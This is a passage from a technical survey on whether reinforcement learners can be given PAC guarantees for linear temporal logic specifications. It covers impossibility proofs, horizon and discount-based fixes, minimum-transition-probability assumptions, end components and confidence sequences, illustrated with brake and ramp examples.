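The remaining step is to show that every infinite-horizon formula has an uncommittable word, which uses two of Manna and Pnueli's classes. A guarantee formula, such as F g, is one that some finite prefix confirms whenever it is true. A safety formula, such as G g, is one that some finite prefix refutes whenever it is false. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes, so an infinite-horizon formula is outside at least one of them. Yang and colleagues prove that every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable accepted word, and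 that every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejected word.

Their proof translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite word step by step and accepts or rejects it according to which states recur forever. Since the machine is finite, it eventually repeats some set of states forever, and these form either an accepting or a rejecting cycle. The machine for G g has two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". The loop on "no violation yet" is accepting, the loop on "violated" is rejecting, and a path leads from the first to the second.

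Yang and colleagues claim that if a formula is not a guarantee formula, its machine must contain an accepting cycle reachable from the start and a path from that cycle to a rejecting cycle, as the machine for G g does. If no accepting cycle were reachable, the formula would always be false, and therefore finitary. If accepting cycles were reachable but none had a path to a rejecting cycle, acceptance would be certain once the machine reached a state on an accepting cycle. A finite stretch would then confirm the formula, making it a guarantee formula. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the path exists. Of the word's four parts, a leads from the start to the accepting cycle, b goes once round it, c leads on to the rejecting cycle, and d goes once round that. The argument for formulas that are not safety formulas is the same with accepting and rejecting exchanged.

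### Counting bad policies over an endless run of learning

The learner of Alur and colleagues outputs a policy after every step, without ever stopping. Its PAC guarantee is that, except with probability δ, at most N of these policies are bad, meaning that they miss the tolerance ε. The bad policies need not come first, so a learner could output good policies for a year, then a few bad ones, then good ones again, and still meet the definition.

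Alur and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that no algorithm has such a guarantee for the class of safety specifications. Their proof uses the two brakes again, except that the robot now starts with brake 1 set and can switch to brake 2 at any time, but can never switch back. They consider three environments. In the first, brake 1 is perfect and brake 2 slips with probability q per step. In the second, brake 2 is perfect and brake 1 slips with probability q per step. In the third, both are perfect.

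No policy is near-optimal in both environments with a faulty brake if ε is below 1/2. To prove this, suppose a policy scores at least 1 − ε when brake 1 is perfect. Switching to brake 2 would eventually lead to a slip, so the policy must have a probability of at least 1 − ε of never switching. Now suppose the same policy runs where brake 1 is faulty. The probability that it is still using brake 1 when that brake first slips, at step t, is at least q(1 − q)^(t−1)(1 − ε). Summed over all t, this is 1 − ε. The policy therefore fails with probability at least 1 − ε, although switching at once would have succeeded with certainty.

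Now suppose some algorithm has the guarantee. Let δ = 0.1, let N be the permitted number of bad policies, and consider the first K = 2N + 1 policies the algorithm outputs. We can make q, the brake's chance of slipping at each step, so small that K samples contain no slip with probability at least 0.9. For example, if N is a million, K is about two million, and q can be one in 20 million.

We first run the algorithm in the third environment, where nothing ever slips, and judge its output by the standards of the two faulty environments. Each of the K policies is bad for at least one faulty environment, so the numbers of bad policies for the two environments add up to at least 2N + 1. If at most N were bad for each environment, the total would be at most 2N. So the list cannot pass both tests, and the probabilities of passing them sum to at most 1.

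Now suppose the algorithm runs in either faulty environment. By the guarantee, at most N of the first K policies are bad in that environment with probability at least 0.9. The probability that no brake slips during the first K samples is also at least 0.9, so both events occur together with probability at least 0.8. Any sequence of events without a slip is at least as likely in the environment with two perfect brakes. The list therefore passes each of the two tests in that environment with probability at least 0.8. These two probabilities sum to at least 1.6, but they can sum to at most 1, so no such algorithm exists.

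Alur and colleagues add that the proof, with some modification, also works for reachability specifications such as F g. They also conclude that long-run average reward has no PAC guarantee, because one can encode a safety specification in it.

### How the two theorems differ in strength

The theorem of Yang and colleagues is stronger than Theorem 9, mainly because it applies to each formula separately. Theorem 9 shows only that no one algorithm can handle the whole class of safety specifications, and a single bad specification is enough to prove that. It leaves open whether some other infinite-horizon formula might be learnable. Yang and colleagues use uncommittable words to rule this out, so they can identify exactly which formulas have a PAC guarantee. They also point out that Theorem 9 uses "safety" more narrowly, to cover only requirements that every state be of an allowed kind, and that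 Alur and colleagues consider only simulators with steps and resets. Yang and colleagues believe that the proof of Theorem 9 would extend to a generative model.

The choice of how to count mistakes makes little difference, because a learner that meets one kind of guarantee can be converted into one that meets the other, with a sample size that is still finite and independent of the environment. Suppose a learner finds a near-optimal policy after N samples. It can output anything during those samples and then repeat the final policy forever, which produces at most N bad policies. Conversely, suppose a learner outputs at most N bad policies in all. One can stop it after N/δ policies and pick one of them at random. The pick is bad with probability at most δ, on top of the probability δ that the guarantee itself fails.

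Theorem 9 also gives a looser bound. At q = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, its proof rules out every N up to 52, because 105 is the most samples that can be drawn with at least a 0.9 probability of no slips. The bound of Yang and colleagues is 1,609. One figure counts bad policies and the other counts samples, but both grow in proportion to 1/q.

### The order of quantifiers

It is easy to misread these theorems as describing an environment in which learning is impossible. There is no such environment. A PAC guarantee for G g would mean this:

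Some learner succeeds with the same fixed number of samples in every environment with the given numbers of states and actions.

The theorems show that for every learner and every sample size N, there is an environment in which the learner fails with N samples. The proofs first fix the learner and N, then choose q and whichever of the two twin environments the learner handles worse. A larger N requires a smaller q, and therefore a different environment.

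If the sample size may instead depend on the environment, the guarantee becomes possible:

There is a learner such that, in every environment, some finite sample size is enough.

With the levers at q = 0.001, for example, 1,609 samples are enough for δ = 0.1. Every finite environment has a smallest nonzero transition probability, so if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the probability that it has seen every possible transition approaches one. Once it has seen them all, it has the right transition graph, and by Chatterjee's theorem small errors in the remaining estimates do little harm. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a sharper result for reaching a target. Their algorithm keeps lowering its guess at the smallest transition probability, and with probability one there is a finite stage after which it outputs only optimal policies. But this stage depends on the environment,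 so the learner cannot tell whether it has reached that stage.

The impossibility proofs also depend on the definition requiring one algorithm for all environments. Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper states this requirement, but their 2023 paper words the definition so that only the bound on the sample size must be the same for all environments, and the algorithm can differ. Taken literally, the 2023 wording would make every objective learnable, because for any given environment there is a trivial algorithm that ignores its samples and outputs that environment's best policy. The 2021 definition is evidently the intended one.

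A learner might also decide when to stop, for example by pulling levers until something moves. As with two perfect brakes, it would then never stop in a third environment where the levers do nothing.

Suppose we require the learner to stop eventually in every environment, including the one where the levers do nothing. Then there is some number M such that, in that environment, it stops within M pulls with probability at least 0.99. Choose q so that M pulls move nothing with probability 0.99. In both A and B, the learner now stops without having seen anything move with probability at least 0.98. It must then guess, so in one of the two environments it fails with probability at least 0.49. Letting the learner decide when to stop therefore does no better than fixing the number of pulls in advance, unless it may run forever in some environments.

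Checking a given policy instead of learning one does not always help either. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) proved in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that if the number of samples may depend only on δ and the size of the environment, rare transitions also prevent a learner from finding or checking a certificate that the policy reaches its target almost surely.

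## Changing the specification so that small errors stay small

Some researchers respond to the impossibility results by changing the specification. Littman and colleagues consider "forever" too unforgiving for a learner, so they keep the operators of temporal logic but limit how long each one applies. Alur and colleagues discount the operators instead, so that designers can keep an expressive logic and still have a PAC guarantee.

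### Safety for a fixed number of steps

The simplest change is to require safety for H steps. This specification is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove this by turning the formula into a reward:

1. They compile the formula into a finite automaton that reads the run step by step and reaches an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. For "safe for H steps", the automaton counts safe steps and gives up at the first unsafe one.
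2. They run the automaton alongside the environment, so that each state of the combined system records both where the robot is and how far the automaton has got.
3. They pay a reward of 1 when the automaton enters its accepting state, and nothing otherwise.

A run then earns 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability. No reward arrives after step H, so any PAC algorithm for rewards over H steps will do. Yang and colleagues use one that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

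(S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, where S is the number of states in the combined system and A the number of actions. No transition probability occurs in the bound. A horizon ten times longer multiplies the first term by 1,000 and the second by 10,000, and the longer count also adds states.

This bound covers the worst environments. On the ramp, the cost grows only in proportion to H. Suppose the learner knows that at least one of the two brakes is perfect. It tests brake 1 n times, and chooses brake 2 if brake 1 slips and brake 1 if it doesn't. A slip probability of ε/H or less costs at most ε over H steps. So the learner chooses badly only if brake 1 slips more often than that and still passes every trial, which has a probability of at most e^(−nε/H). Setting this equal to δ gives

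n = (H/ε) · ln(1/δ).

With H = 10,000 and both ε and δ at 0.05, about 600,000 trials are enough, which is 60 times H, the period for which the robot has to be safe. The number of trials, n, goes to infinity as H does.

A fixed horizon also makes the logic less expressive. In LTL on finite traces (LTLf), the usual language for this setting, a formula describes a run that ends. Alur and colleagues point out that G F up and F G up then both mean that the pendulum is up at the last step, so the designer can no longer use them to distinguish holding the pendulum up from letting it fall and return.

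Finite traces still suit reinforcement learning, because learners usually train in episodes. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) apply them to several learners at once, each with its own formula. They too give the reward at the end of the episode if the automaton accepts, and they then run the trained policies again to compute confidence intervals for the satisfaction probabilities. Building the automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but they report that existing tools need only milliseconds for typical formulas. They also consider discounting the final reward. When all episodes have the same length, this multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. When episodes can end early, discounting favours policies that satisfy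 the formula sooner.

### Demands that expire at random

A designer may have no particular H in mind. In the geometric temporal logic of Littman and colleagues, each operator instead expires at a random time. Here, an operator continues at each step with probability μ and expires with probability 1 − μ, although their translation tables use μ for the probability of expiring. "Always g" succeeds if g holds until the operator expires, and "eventually g" fails if the operator expires before g comes true. With μ = 0.9, an operator lasts about ten steps on average.

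On the ramp, let V be the probability that a robot satisfies the expiring version of G g if it always sets a brake with slip probability q. With probability 1 − μ the demand expires and the robot has succeeded. With probability μ the demand continues, and the brake then has to hold, which it does with probability 1 − q. After that the robot is in the same position as at the start. So

V = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − q)V,

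and solving for V gives

V = (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + μq).

With μ = 0.9, a perfect brake has V = 1, a brake with q = 0.001 has V = 0.991, and a brake with q = 0.1 has V = 0.526. The formula for V is the same as the one for the scaled discounted value of a brake, with μ in place of γ.

V no longer jumps at q = 0. An error in q changes V by at most μ/(1 − μ) times the error, or 9 times for μ = 0.9. If one brake is perfect and ε is 0.05, the other brake is a bad choice only if it slips more than about once in 171 steps. A learner can detect such a brake with 95 percent probability in 511 trials, a number it can calculate beforehand.

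Unlike G g, the expiring demand also ranks two faulty brakes sensibly. With μ = 0.9, a brake that slips once in a million steps scores 0.99999, and one that slips every other step scores 0.18.

To find a policy, Littman and colleagues translate the formula into a small MDP with an accepting and a rejecting end state, in which expiry is a random transition. They combine this MDP with the environment, put a reward of 1 on the accepting state and use a standard planner. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid of 25 cells has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then reach a green cell. Each move has a 0.02 probability of going in an unintended direction. The combined system has 98 states. Under the best policy, the robot goes around a wall of blue cells to reach red, then straight through the wall to reach green, because the ban on blue ends at the red cell.

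Alur and colleagues complain that the meaning of nested operators in this logic is unclear. Yang and colleagues made it precise in their 2023 paper by giving each operator its own independent sequence of random expiry events. If all the operators in a formula happen to expire at the same step, nothing after that step can affect the result. If each of m operators expires with probability θ per step, the chance that they have not all expired together within H steps is

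(1 − θ^m)^H.

With θ = 0.1, this falls below 0.05 after 29 steps for one operator, 299 for two and 2,995 for three. The horizon needed for the proof therefore grows quickly with nesting, but it does not depend on the environment.

### Discounted temporal logic

Discounting can also work without random expiry. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, extended LTL with operators that give less weight to later events. They also studied a variant in which the weight tends to a value such as 1/2 instead of 0, for designers who are ambivalent about the distant future rather than pessimistic. Alur and colleagues adapted the logic to unknown environments. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, which depends on a discount factor λ below 1:

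- "Eventually g" scores λ^n if g first becomes true at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always g" scores 1 − λ^n if g first becomes false at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the score from 1.

The value of a policy is its expected score. For a single "always", this matches geometric logic with μ = λ, where a demand that expires at random is still in force at step n with probability λ^n. The two logics differ when a formula combines operators. For "eventually at the dock and always in the room", discounted LTL takes the smaller of the two scores, while geometric logic multiplies them because its demands expire independently.

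For a single "always", the score is also an ordinary discounted reward. Pay the robot 1 − λ for every step until the first violation, and nothing afterwards. If the violation comes at step n, the discounted total is

(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(n−1)) = 1 − λ^n.

Alur and colleagues prove that a similar approach works for every formula whose operators share one discount factor. They construct a reward machine, a finite automaton that gives a reward on each transition, so that the discounted sum of the rewards equals the formula's score. Any PAC algorithm for discounted reward then applies. Under Zurek and Chen's bound, the number of samples per state-action pair grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ) if the tolerance is measured on the scale from 0 to 1.

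If the operators have different discount factors, a PAC algorithm still exists. Alur and colleagues choose a number of steps T of at least log ε / log λ, where λ is now the largest discount factor in the formula. Two runs that agree up to step T then differ in score by at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.99, T is 299. They unroll the environment for T steps, store the history in the state, and give the score as the reward at the end. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with T, so the construction proves that learning is possible but isn't a practical method.

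Different discount factors also complicate planning. Suppose a robot waits at a door that opens at a random time. It then has to spend a long stretch at the bench, starting as early as possible, and still get to the dock soon. If it waits j steps at the door and then spends k steps at the bench, its score is the smaller of

λ₁^j · (1 − λ₂^k) and λ₂^(j+k).

The first quantity rises with k and the second falls, so the best k is close to the point where they are equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the robot should stay at the bench for about 127 steps if it waited 10 steps at the door, and for about 475 if it waited 50. The wait has no upper limit, so no finite memory is enough for the best policy. Plain LTL never requires infinite memory. Alur and colleagues summarise the trade-off as follows:

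| Specification | Memory the best policy needs | Planning with known probabilities | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Finite | Solved | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | Infinite | Open in 2023 | Possible |
| Discounted LTL, one factor | Finite | Solved | Possible |

### Continuity on endless runs

Fixed horizons, random expiry and discounting all work for the same reason, which Yang and colleagues state as a general theorem. They define the distance between two runs as 2^(−L), where L is the number of steps before the runs first differ. An objective is any rule that gives each run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

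The specification G g scores a run 1 if g is always true and 0 otherwise, and this score is not continuous. A run in which g is true forever and a run in which g is true for H steps and false afterwards are only 2^(−H) apart, but their scores are 1 and 0 however large H is. So for any ε below 1, no H guarantees that runs agreeing on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Under discounted LTL, the same two runs score 1 and 1 − λ^H, and the difference shrinks to 0 as H grows.

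Every objective of this kind is PAC-learnable. To prove this, Yang and colleagues find the H for a small tolerance and replace the objective with one that depends only on the first H steps. They extend each possible opening of H steps in some arbitrary way, such as by repeating one state and action forever, and give every run with that opening the score of the extended run. The new score is within the tolerance of the old one on every run, and a PAC algorithm for finite horizons can maximise it. A policy that does well on the new objective does nearly as well on the old one. It loses at most the tolerance in learning and at most the tolerance again in each of the two conversions between the objectives, so a tolerance of ε/3 keeps the total loss within ε.

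Continuity guarantees that a suitable H exists, but the learner also has to calculate it. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a second version for computable objectives. An objective is computable if a program that reads the run step by step can output closer and closer approximations to the score, with a known error bound for each. The program outputs each approximation after a finite number of steps, so later steps cannot change the score by much. Every computable objective is therefore continuous, and another program can calculate H. G g is not computable, because no finite number of steps can confirm that it holds.

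The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that scores 0 on the single run abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 on every other run. The objective is discontinuous at that run, but a policy that uses only the current state has no chance of producing the run in a finite environment. Any such policy is therefore optimal, so there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in use that resembles this one.

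The theorem lets researchers check an objective without analysing any environment or algorithm. Yang and colleagues applied it to reward machines, geometric temporal logic and a scheme that approximates LTL with two discount factors, as long as those factors stay fixed. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related result for a learner that receives its task as a finite automaton and must handle many such tasks. The set of allowed automata is finite, so the environment and the automata together form one larger finite MDP. Any algorithm with a PAC guarantee for discounted reward keeps that guarantee in the larger MDP.

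### A certain late failure can score higher than a small early risk

The objection to all these changes is that they alter the task. Suppose the robot on the ramp can either drive across a gap to a ledge or stay behind a wedge. The crossing fails immediately with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the robot safe forever. The wedge is certain to give way at step 1,000.

| Specification | Cross the gap | Stay behind the wedge |
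|---|---|---|
| Safe forever (G g) | 0.99 | 0 |
| Safe for 500 steps | 0.99 | 1 |
| Safe for 2,000 steps | 0.99 | 0 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.99996 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.999 | 0.9900 | 0.632 |

With λ = 0.99, a learner that maximises the discounted score will choose the wedge, although every run then ends in failure. Increasing λ to 0.999 makes it avoid the wedge. But if the wedge lasted 10,000 steps, it would score 0.99995 with λ = 0.999, and the learner would again choose it. For every λ below 1, a late enough failure lowers the score less than the risk at the gap does.

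To choose λ well, the designer has to know roughly when failures happen, which depends on the environment. Littman and colleagues objected to rewards because the right values depend on unknown probabilities. Their logic removes that problem in their example with two routes, but having to choose μ brings some of it back.

Discounting can also favor a fast, risky route over a slow, safe one. Suppose one route takes the robot to the dock in 5 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise wrecks it, while another takes 50 steps and always succeeds. With λ = 0.99, "eventually at the dock" has a value of 0.86 on the short route and 0.61 on the long one. Under plain LTL, the values are 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the long one.

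Under discounted LTL, a run can score fairly well even on a contradictory specification. No run satisfies "always in the room and eventually outside it", but in an example from Alur and colleagues, a robot that stays for 69 steps and then leaves scores about 0.5 with λ = 0.99. They regard such degrees of satisfaction as useful because a learner that cannot avoid failure should at least delay it. That is reasonable when failure is unavoidable, but at the gap the robot could avoid failure with probability 0.99.

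One problem is that an expected score combines how often runs fail with how late they fail. With λ = 0.99, an expected score of about 0.9 could mean that every run fails around step 229, or that one run in ten fails immediately and the rest never fail. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, likewise note that the expected discounted sum gives little information about how the sums are distributed.

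For "always g", using the probability that the score reaches a threshold brings back either a fixed horizon or the discontinuity of G g. With λ = 0.99, a score of at least 0.99 means being safe for the first 459 steps, and a score of 1 means being safe forever, which is G g itself. Bertrand and colleagues describe the general difficulty for systems with known probabilities. The first n steps give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of exceeding a threshold. As n grows, the gap between the bounds shrinks to the probability that the sum equals the threshold exactly, which may be positive. Their algorithm closes the gap by computing that probability separately, which requires the transition probabilities.

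### Systems with finite lives

Supporters of these specifications can reply that no real system runs forever. If the owner will scrap the robot after 500 steps, the wedge is the right choice because it will outlast the robot. If the robot's working life instead ends with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of everything else, the discounted score with λ = 0.99 is exactly the probability that the robot completes its working life without an accident. For such a robot, G g distorts the task because it counts accidents that could happen only after that working life ends.

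This is a good reply when H or λ matches the system's actual lifetime. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 100 after ten seconds, so λ = 0.99 describes a very short life. Ten years of service would be about three billion steps. By the calculation for the two brakes, a learner needs about 60 lifetimes of trials to get within 0.05 of the best policy with 95 percent confidence, which is 600 years for a single robot at normal speed. Many robots or a fast simulator would shorten this. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement to about 3,000 lifetimes. A finite horizon makes the guarantee possible, but for a long-lived system it may still require too many trials.

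The designer also has to consider what happens after step H. A robot can satisfy "safe for H steps" while rolling towards the edge at step H. This is harmless if someone resets the robot then, but not if the owner keeps it running for another year. The designer could also require the robot to be at the dock at step H, and the specification would still be finitary and learnable. But this protects the robot afterwards only if the dock is permanently safe, which trials of H steps cannot establish.

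## Assuming a smallest possible transition probability

Trials can establish that the dock is permanently safe if the learner also knows the minimum transition probability p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability in the environment. If p_min is 0.01, a brake either never slips or slips with probability at least 0.01 at each step. The learner can then keep G g without adding a horizon or discounting.

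The impossibility proofs do not work under this assumption because they require shrinking q after fixing the number of samples N, and q cannot fall below p_min. The theorems remain true, since N now depends on p_min, which the original definition of a PAC guarantee does not allow.

### How many clean trials rule out a slip

Suppose the learner tries a brake n times and it never slips. If the brake can slip at all, it does so with probability at least p_min, so the chance of this clean record is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Requiring that chance to be at most δ gives

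n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min).

With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, 688 trials are enough. The clean record still gives only an upper bound on q, but a bound below p_min means that q is 0.

A better statistical method could not reduce this number much, because Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound of 619 samples for the two levers with q = 0.01 and the same failure probability.

To learn the whole transition graph, the learner has to rule out unseen successors for every pair of state and action. An action has at most 1/p_min successors, since their probabilities sum to one. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, therefore divide the total error δ evenly, allowing each possible transition an error of δ·p_min/m when there are m pairs. For a total error of 0.001, the formula then requires this many trials of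 each pair:

| State-action pairs | p_min = 0.01 | p_min = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,146 | 161,173 |
| 8 (the robot in the doorway example) | 1,353 | 181,967 |
| 1,000 | 1,833 | 230,247 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,521 | 299,322 |

The number of trials per pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so a large environment needs more trials mainly because it has more pairs to test. A smaller p_min increases the number of trials in environments of every size, and dividing it by 100 multiplies every entry by more than 100.

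### From the graph to the satisfaction probability

Once the learner has the graph, it can find the states from which the robot can satisfy the specification almost surely. For G g, it starts with the set of all safe states and discards every action that might lead outside this set. It then removes any state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the robot can stay safe forever by using only the remaining actions. The sizes of the nonzero probabilities don't matter, because any chance of leaving the set makes failure possible.

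The doorway robot must stay in the room and also reach the dock. It can do this almost surely only from the dock, since driving from the doorway may end in the corridor and waiting never gets it to the dock. Palasamudram and colleagues explain that the same division works for every LTL formula, after one combines the environment with an automaton for the formula. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching the states from which it can hold almost surely. For the robot, this is 0.9, the probability of reaching the dock.

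The last step is to estimate that probability, which is an ordinary statistical problem. About 1,060 drives from the doorway are enough to estimate q to within 0.05 with 99 percent confidence. An error of 0.05 in q changes the satisfaction probability by only 0.05.

### End components

Most algorithms explore the graph and estimate the probabilities together, though a learner could do these as separate steps. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave the first PAC guarantee of this kind for MDPs and specifications without a time limit. Its learner is given p_min, upper limits on the numbers of states and actions, and the actions available in each state. For each action in each state, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching the target, starting at 0 and 1. It simulates runs, always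 choosing an action with the highest upper bound, and tightens the bounds from the results. It stops when the two bounds at the starting state are within ε of each other.

This procedure can get stuck at the doorway. Suppose the learner already knows that driving succeeds with probability 0.9. Waiting leaves the robot in the doorway, so the upper bound for waiting equals the upper bound for the doorway. The upper bound for the doorway is the larger of the bounds for waiting and driving. The bounds for waiting and the doorway both start at 1 and stay there because each depends on the other, although the true value is 0.9.

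The doorway and the action "wait" form an end component, which is a set of states with some of their actions that never lead out of the set and can take the system from any state in it to any other. Brázdil and colleagues collapse each end component into a single state and remove the actions that stay inside. This leaves only driving in the doorway, and the upper bound falls to 0.9.

End components also determine whether a run satisfies an LTL formula. Brázdil and colleagues combine the environment with the formula's automaton and look for end components in which the system can satisfy the formula forever. For the pendulum task F G up, these are components in which the pendulum is always up. The learner then has to maximise the probability of reaching one of them.

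Before collapsing a component, the learner needs enough evidence that the actions inside it never lead out. If it misses a rare exit to the target, it may give the component a value of 0 when the true value is 1. Brázdil and colleagues use p_min to rule this out, but their test requires a single, extremely long run. For the robot's four states and two actions, with p_min = 0.01, their formula bounds the error by 0.001 only after more than 10⁷⁰ steps. They implemented only the version of their algorithm that is given the transition probabilities.

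### Upper and lower bounds from counts

Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by pooling transition counts from all runs. They accept an end component once the learner has tried, as often as the formula for n requires, each action that seems to stay inside it. The idea comes from *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015), which applies it to Markov chains (environments without a choice of actions).

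They also compute the bounds on the value directly from the counts. Suppose the task is to reach the dock without leaving the room, and the robot has driven from the doorway 10,000 times, ending at the dock 9,000 times and in the corridor 1,000 times. The algorithm subtracts a margin from each observed frequency,

c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of trials and δ_T is the error allowed for each transition. For the robot's eight pairs and p_min = 0.01, δ_T is 0.00000125 and the margin is 0.026. So the dock gets a probability of at least 0.874 and the corridor at least 0.074. The remaining 0.052 is unassigned. If the algorithm counts it as failure, the value is 0.874, and if it counts it as success, the value is 0.926. The upper bound applies only after 1,353 trials of waiting have shown that waiting in the doorway never leads anywhere else.

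Ashok and colleagues compare the two methods on an action that succeeds half the time. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues needs more than a billion steps before it can change a single bound. With the new method, 500 samples give an interval about 0.1 wide.

Their algorithm alternates between simulating and computing bounds. It allows an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the next, and so on, so that the total stays within δ. A user can therefore stop it at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, though the interval may be as wide as 0 to 1.

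Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm on 16 benchmark problems for 30 minutes each. When the learner was given only p_min, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six problems, and on five it was still the whole range from 0 to 1. They then also told the learner how many successors each action has, so that it could tell when it had seen them all. This made the interval narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems. In a 272-state model of a consensus protocol, for example, the width fell from 0.17 to 0.009. Part of this improvement comes from tighter bounds on the unassigned probability, but a large part probably comes from no longer having to rule out unseen transitions. In all 16 problems, the learner estimates the probability of reaching a target. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that one could in principle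 extend the method to LTL as Brázdil and colleagues did.

### A regret guarantee for LTL

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy at the end of learning. Regret measures how much the learner loses along the way. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

An algorithm is regret-free if the average regret, R(K)/K, goes to zero. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) gave the first such algorithm for LTL. The algorithm uses p_min to learn the graph, finds the end components in which the system can satisfy the formula, and then learns to reach them. In each episode it picks the most favourable environment that fits the data so far and follows the best policy for that environment. If the real environment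 is less favourable, the episode produces data that correct the estimate.

With high probability, the regret grows roughly in proportion to √K. The average regret per episode shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. Because the bound is explicit, the user can stop when the average is small enough.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may still use non-optimal policies infinitely often. A learner that used a worthless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would use it only 1,000 times in a million episodes, and its regret over K episodes would grow in proportion to √K. On the ramp, though, this learner would never stop using policies that are certain to fail eventually.

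Majumdar and colleagues call their graph-learning procedure polynomial, but its sample bound contains p_min raised to the power of the number of states. A state may lie behind a chain of rare transitions, and a learner that can only restart from the beginning must make all of those transitions to test that state. For four states, two actions, p_min = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the bound exceeds 10³⁹ steps. The doorway robot would need far fewer because it can reach every state easily, but the bound must hold for the worst environment of that size.

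Their test for end components also seems too strict as written. It checks only maximal end components, those not contained in a larger one, and accepts or rejects each as a whole. If a pendulum can always fall and swing back up, its up and down states belong to the same maximal component. The test for F G up rejects that component because it contains down states, even if the pendulum could stay up forever. Brázdil and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for suitable components inside each maximal one.

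### Confidence sequences

Several of these algorithms belong to statistical model checking, a field that uses simulated runs to estimate the chance that a system meets a specification. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) described the field's usual methods for estimating transition probabilities as quite naive. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the correctness proofs were also wrong.

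The mistake concerns when the learner stops. A 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true probability if the sample size is chosen in advance. Many algorithms instead keep collecting data and computing new intervals until one is narrow enough, allowing each interval the full 5 percent chance of error. The chance that at least one interval is wrong can then be well above 5 percent, and the learner may be more likely to stop at a wrong one. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the standard kinds of interval, there are cases in which an endless series of intervals will miss the true probability at some point with probability one. In practice, they could not reliably make the existing programs fail, because those programs use very cautious intervals.

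A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the series. The learner can look at the data after every sample and stop whenever it likes. The price is small, since after t samples the best such intervals have a width of order

√( (log log t + log(1/δ)) / t ),

while a single interval at a fixed sample size has a width of order √(log(1/δ)/t).

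Ashok and colleagues avoided the mistake in their proof by dividing the error between rounds, but their program did not divide it properly, so some of the intervals they published may be too narrow. Kueffner and colleagues rewrote the program before comparing it with their own methods, and report that their implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average. They scored each method by dividing the number of samples it needed by the number the best method needed for the same problem, then averaging over all problems. The best new method scored 1.3 and the rewritten program scored 50. The older approach of alternating between sampling and computing bounds scored 5.9 when they gave it better intervals and a better schedule. Much of the gain therefore doesn't require confidence sequences, which reduce the number of samples by a further factor of roughly four or five.

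All of these tests assumed a known graph. For an unknown graph, Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of the allowed error, for example half, to learn it first. For each state-action pair, the learner adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors it has seen. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, there can't be another successor, because its probability would have to be at least p_min. Better intervals can speed this up when an action has several successors. For a brake that never slips, the learner still needs at least 619 samples, so the factor of 50 doesn't apply.

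### Where p_min could come from

Samples cannot establish p_min, because a transition that has never been observed could still occur with a probability below any proposed value. Palasamudram and colleagues say that parameters such as p_min are typically unknown in reinforcement learning, which limits the use of guarantees that depend on them. Their own algorithm therefore relies on guessing p_min.

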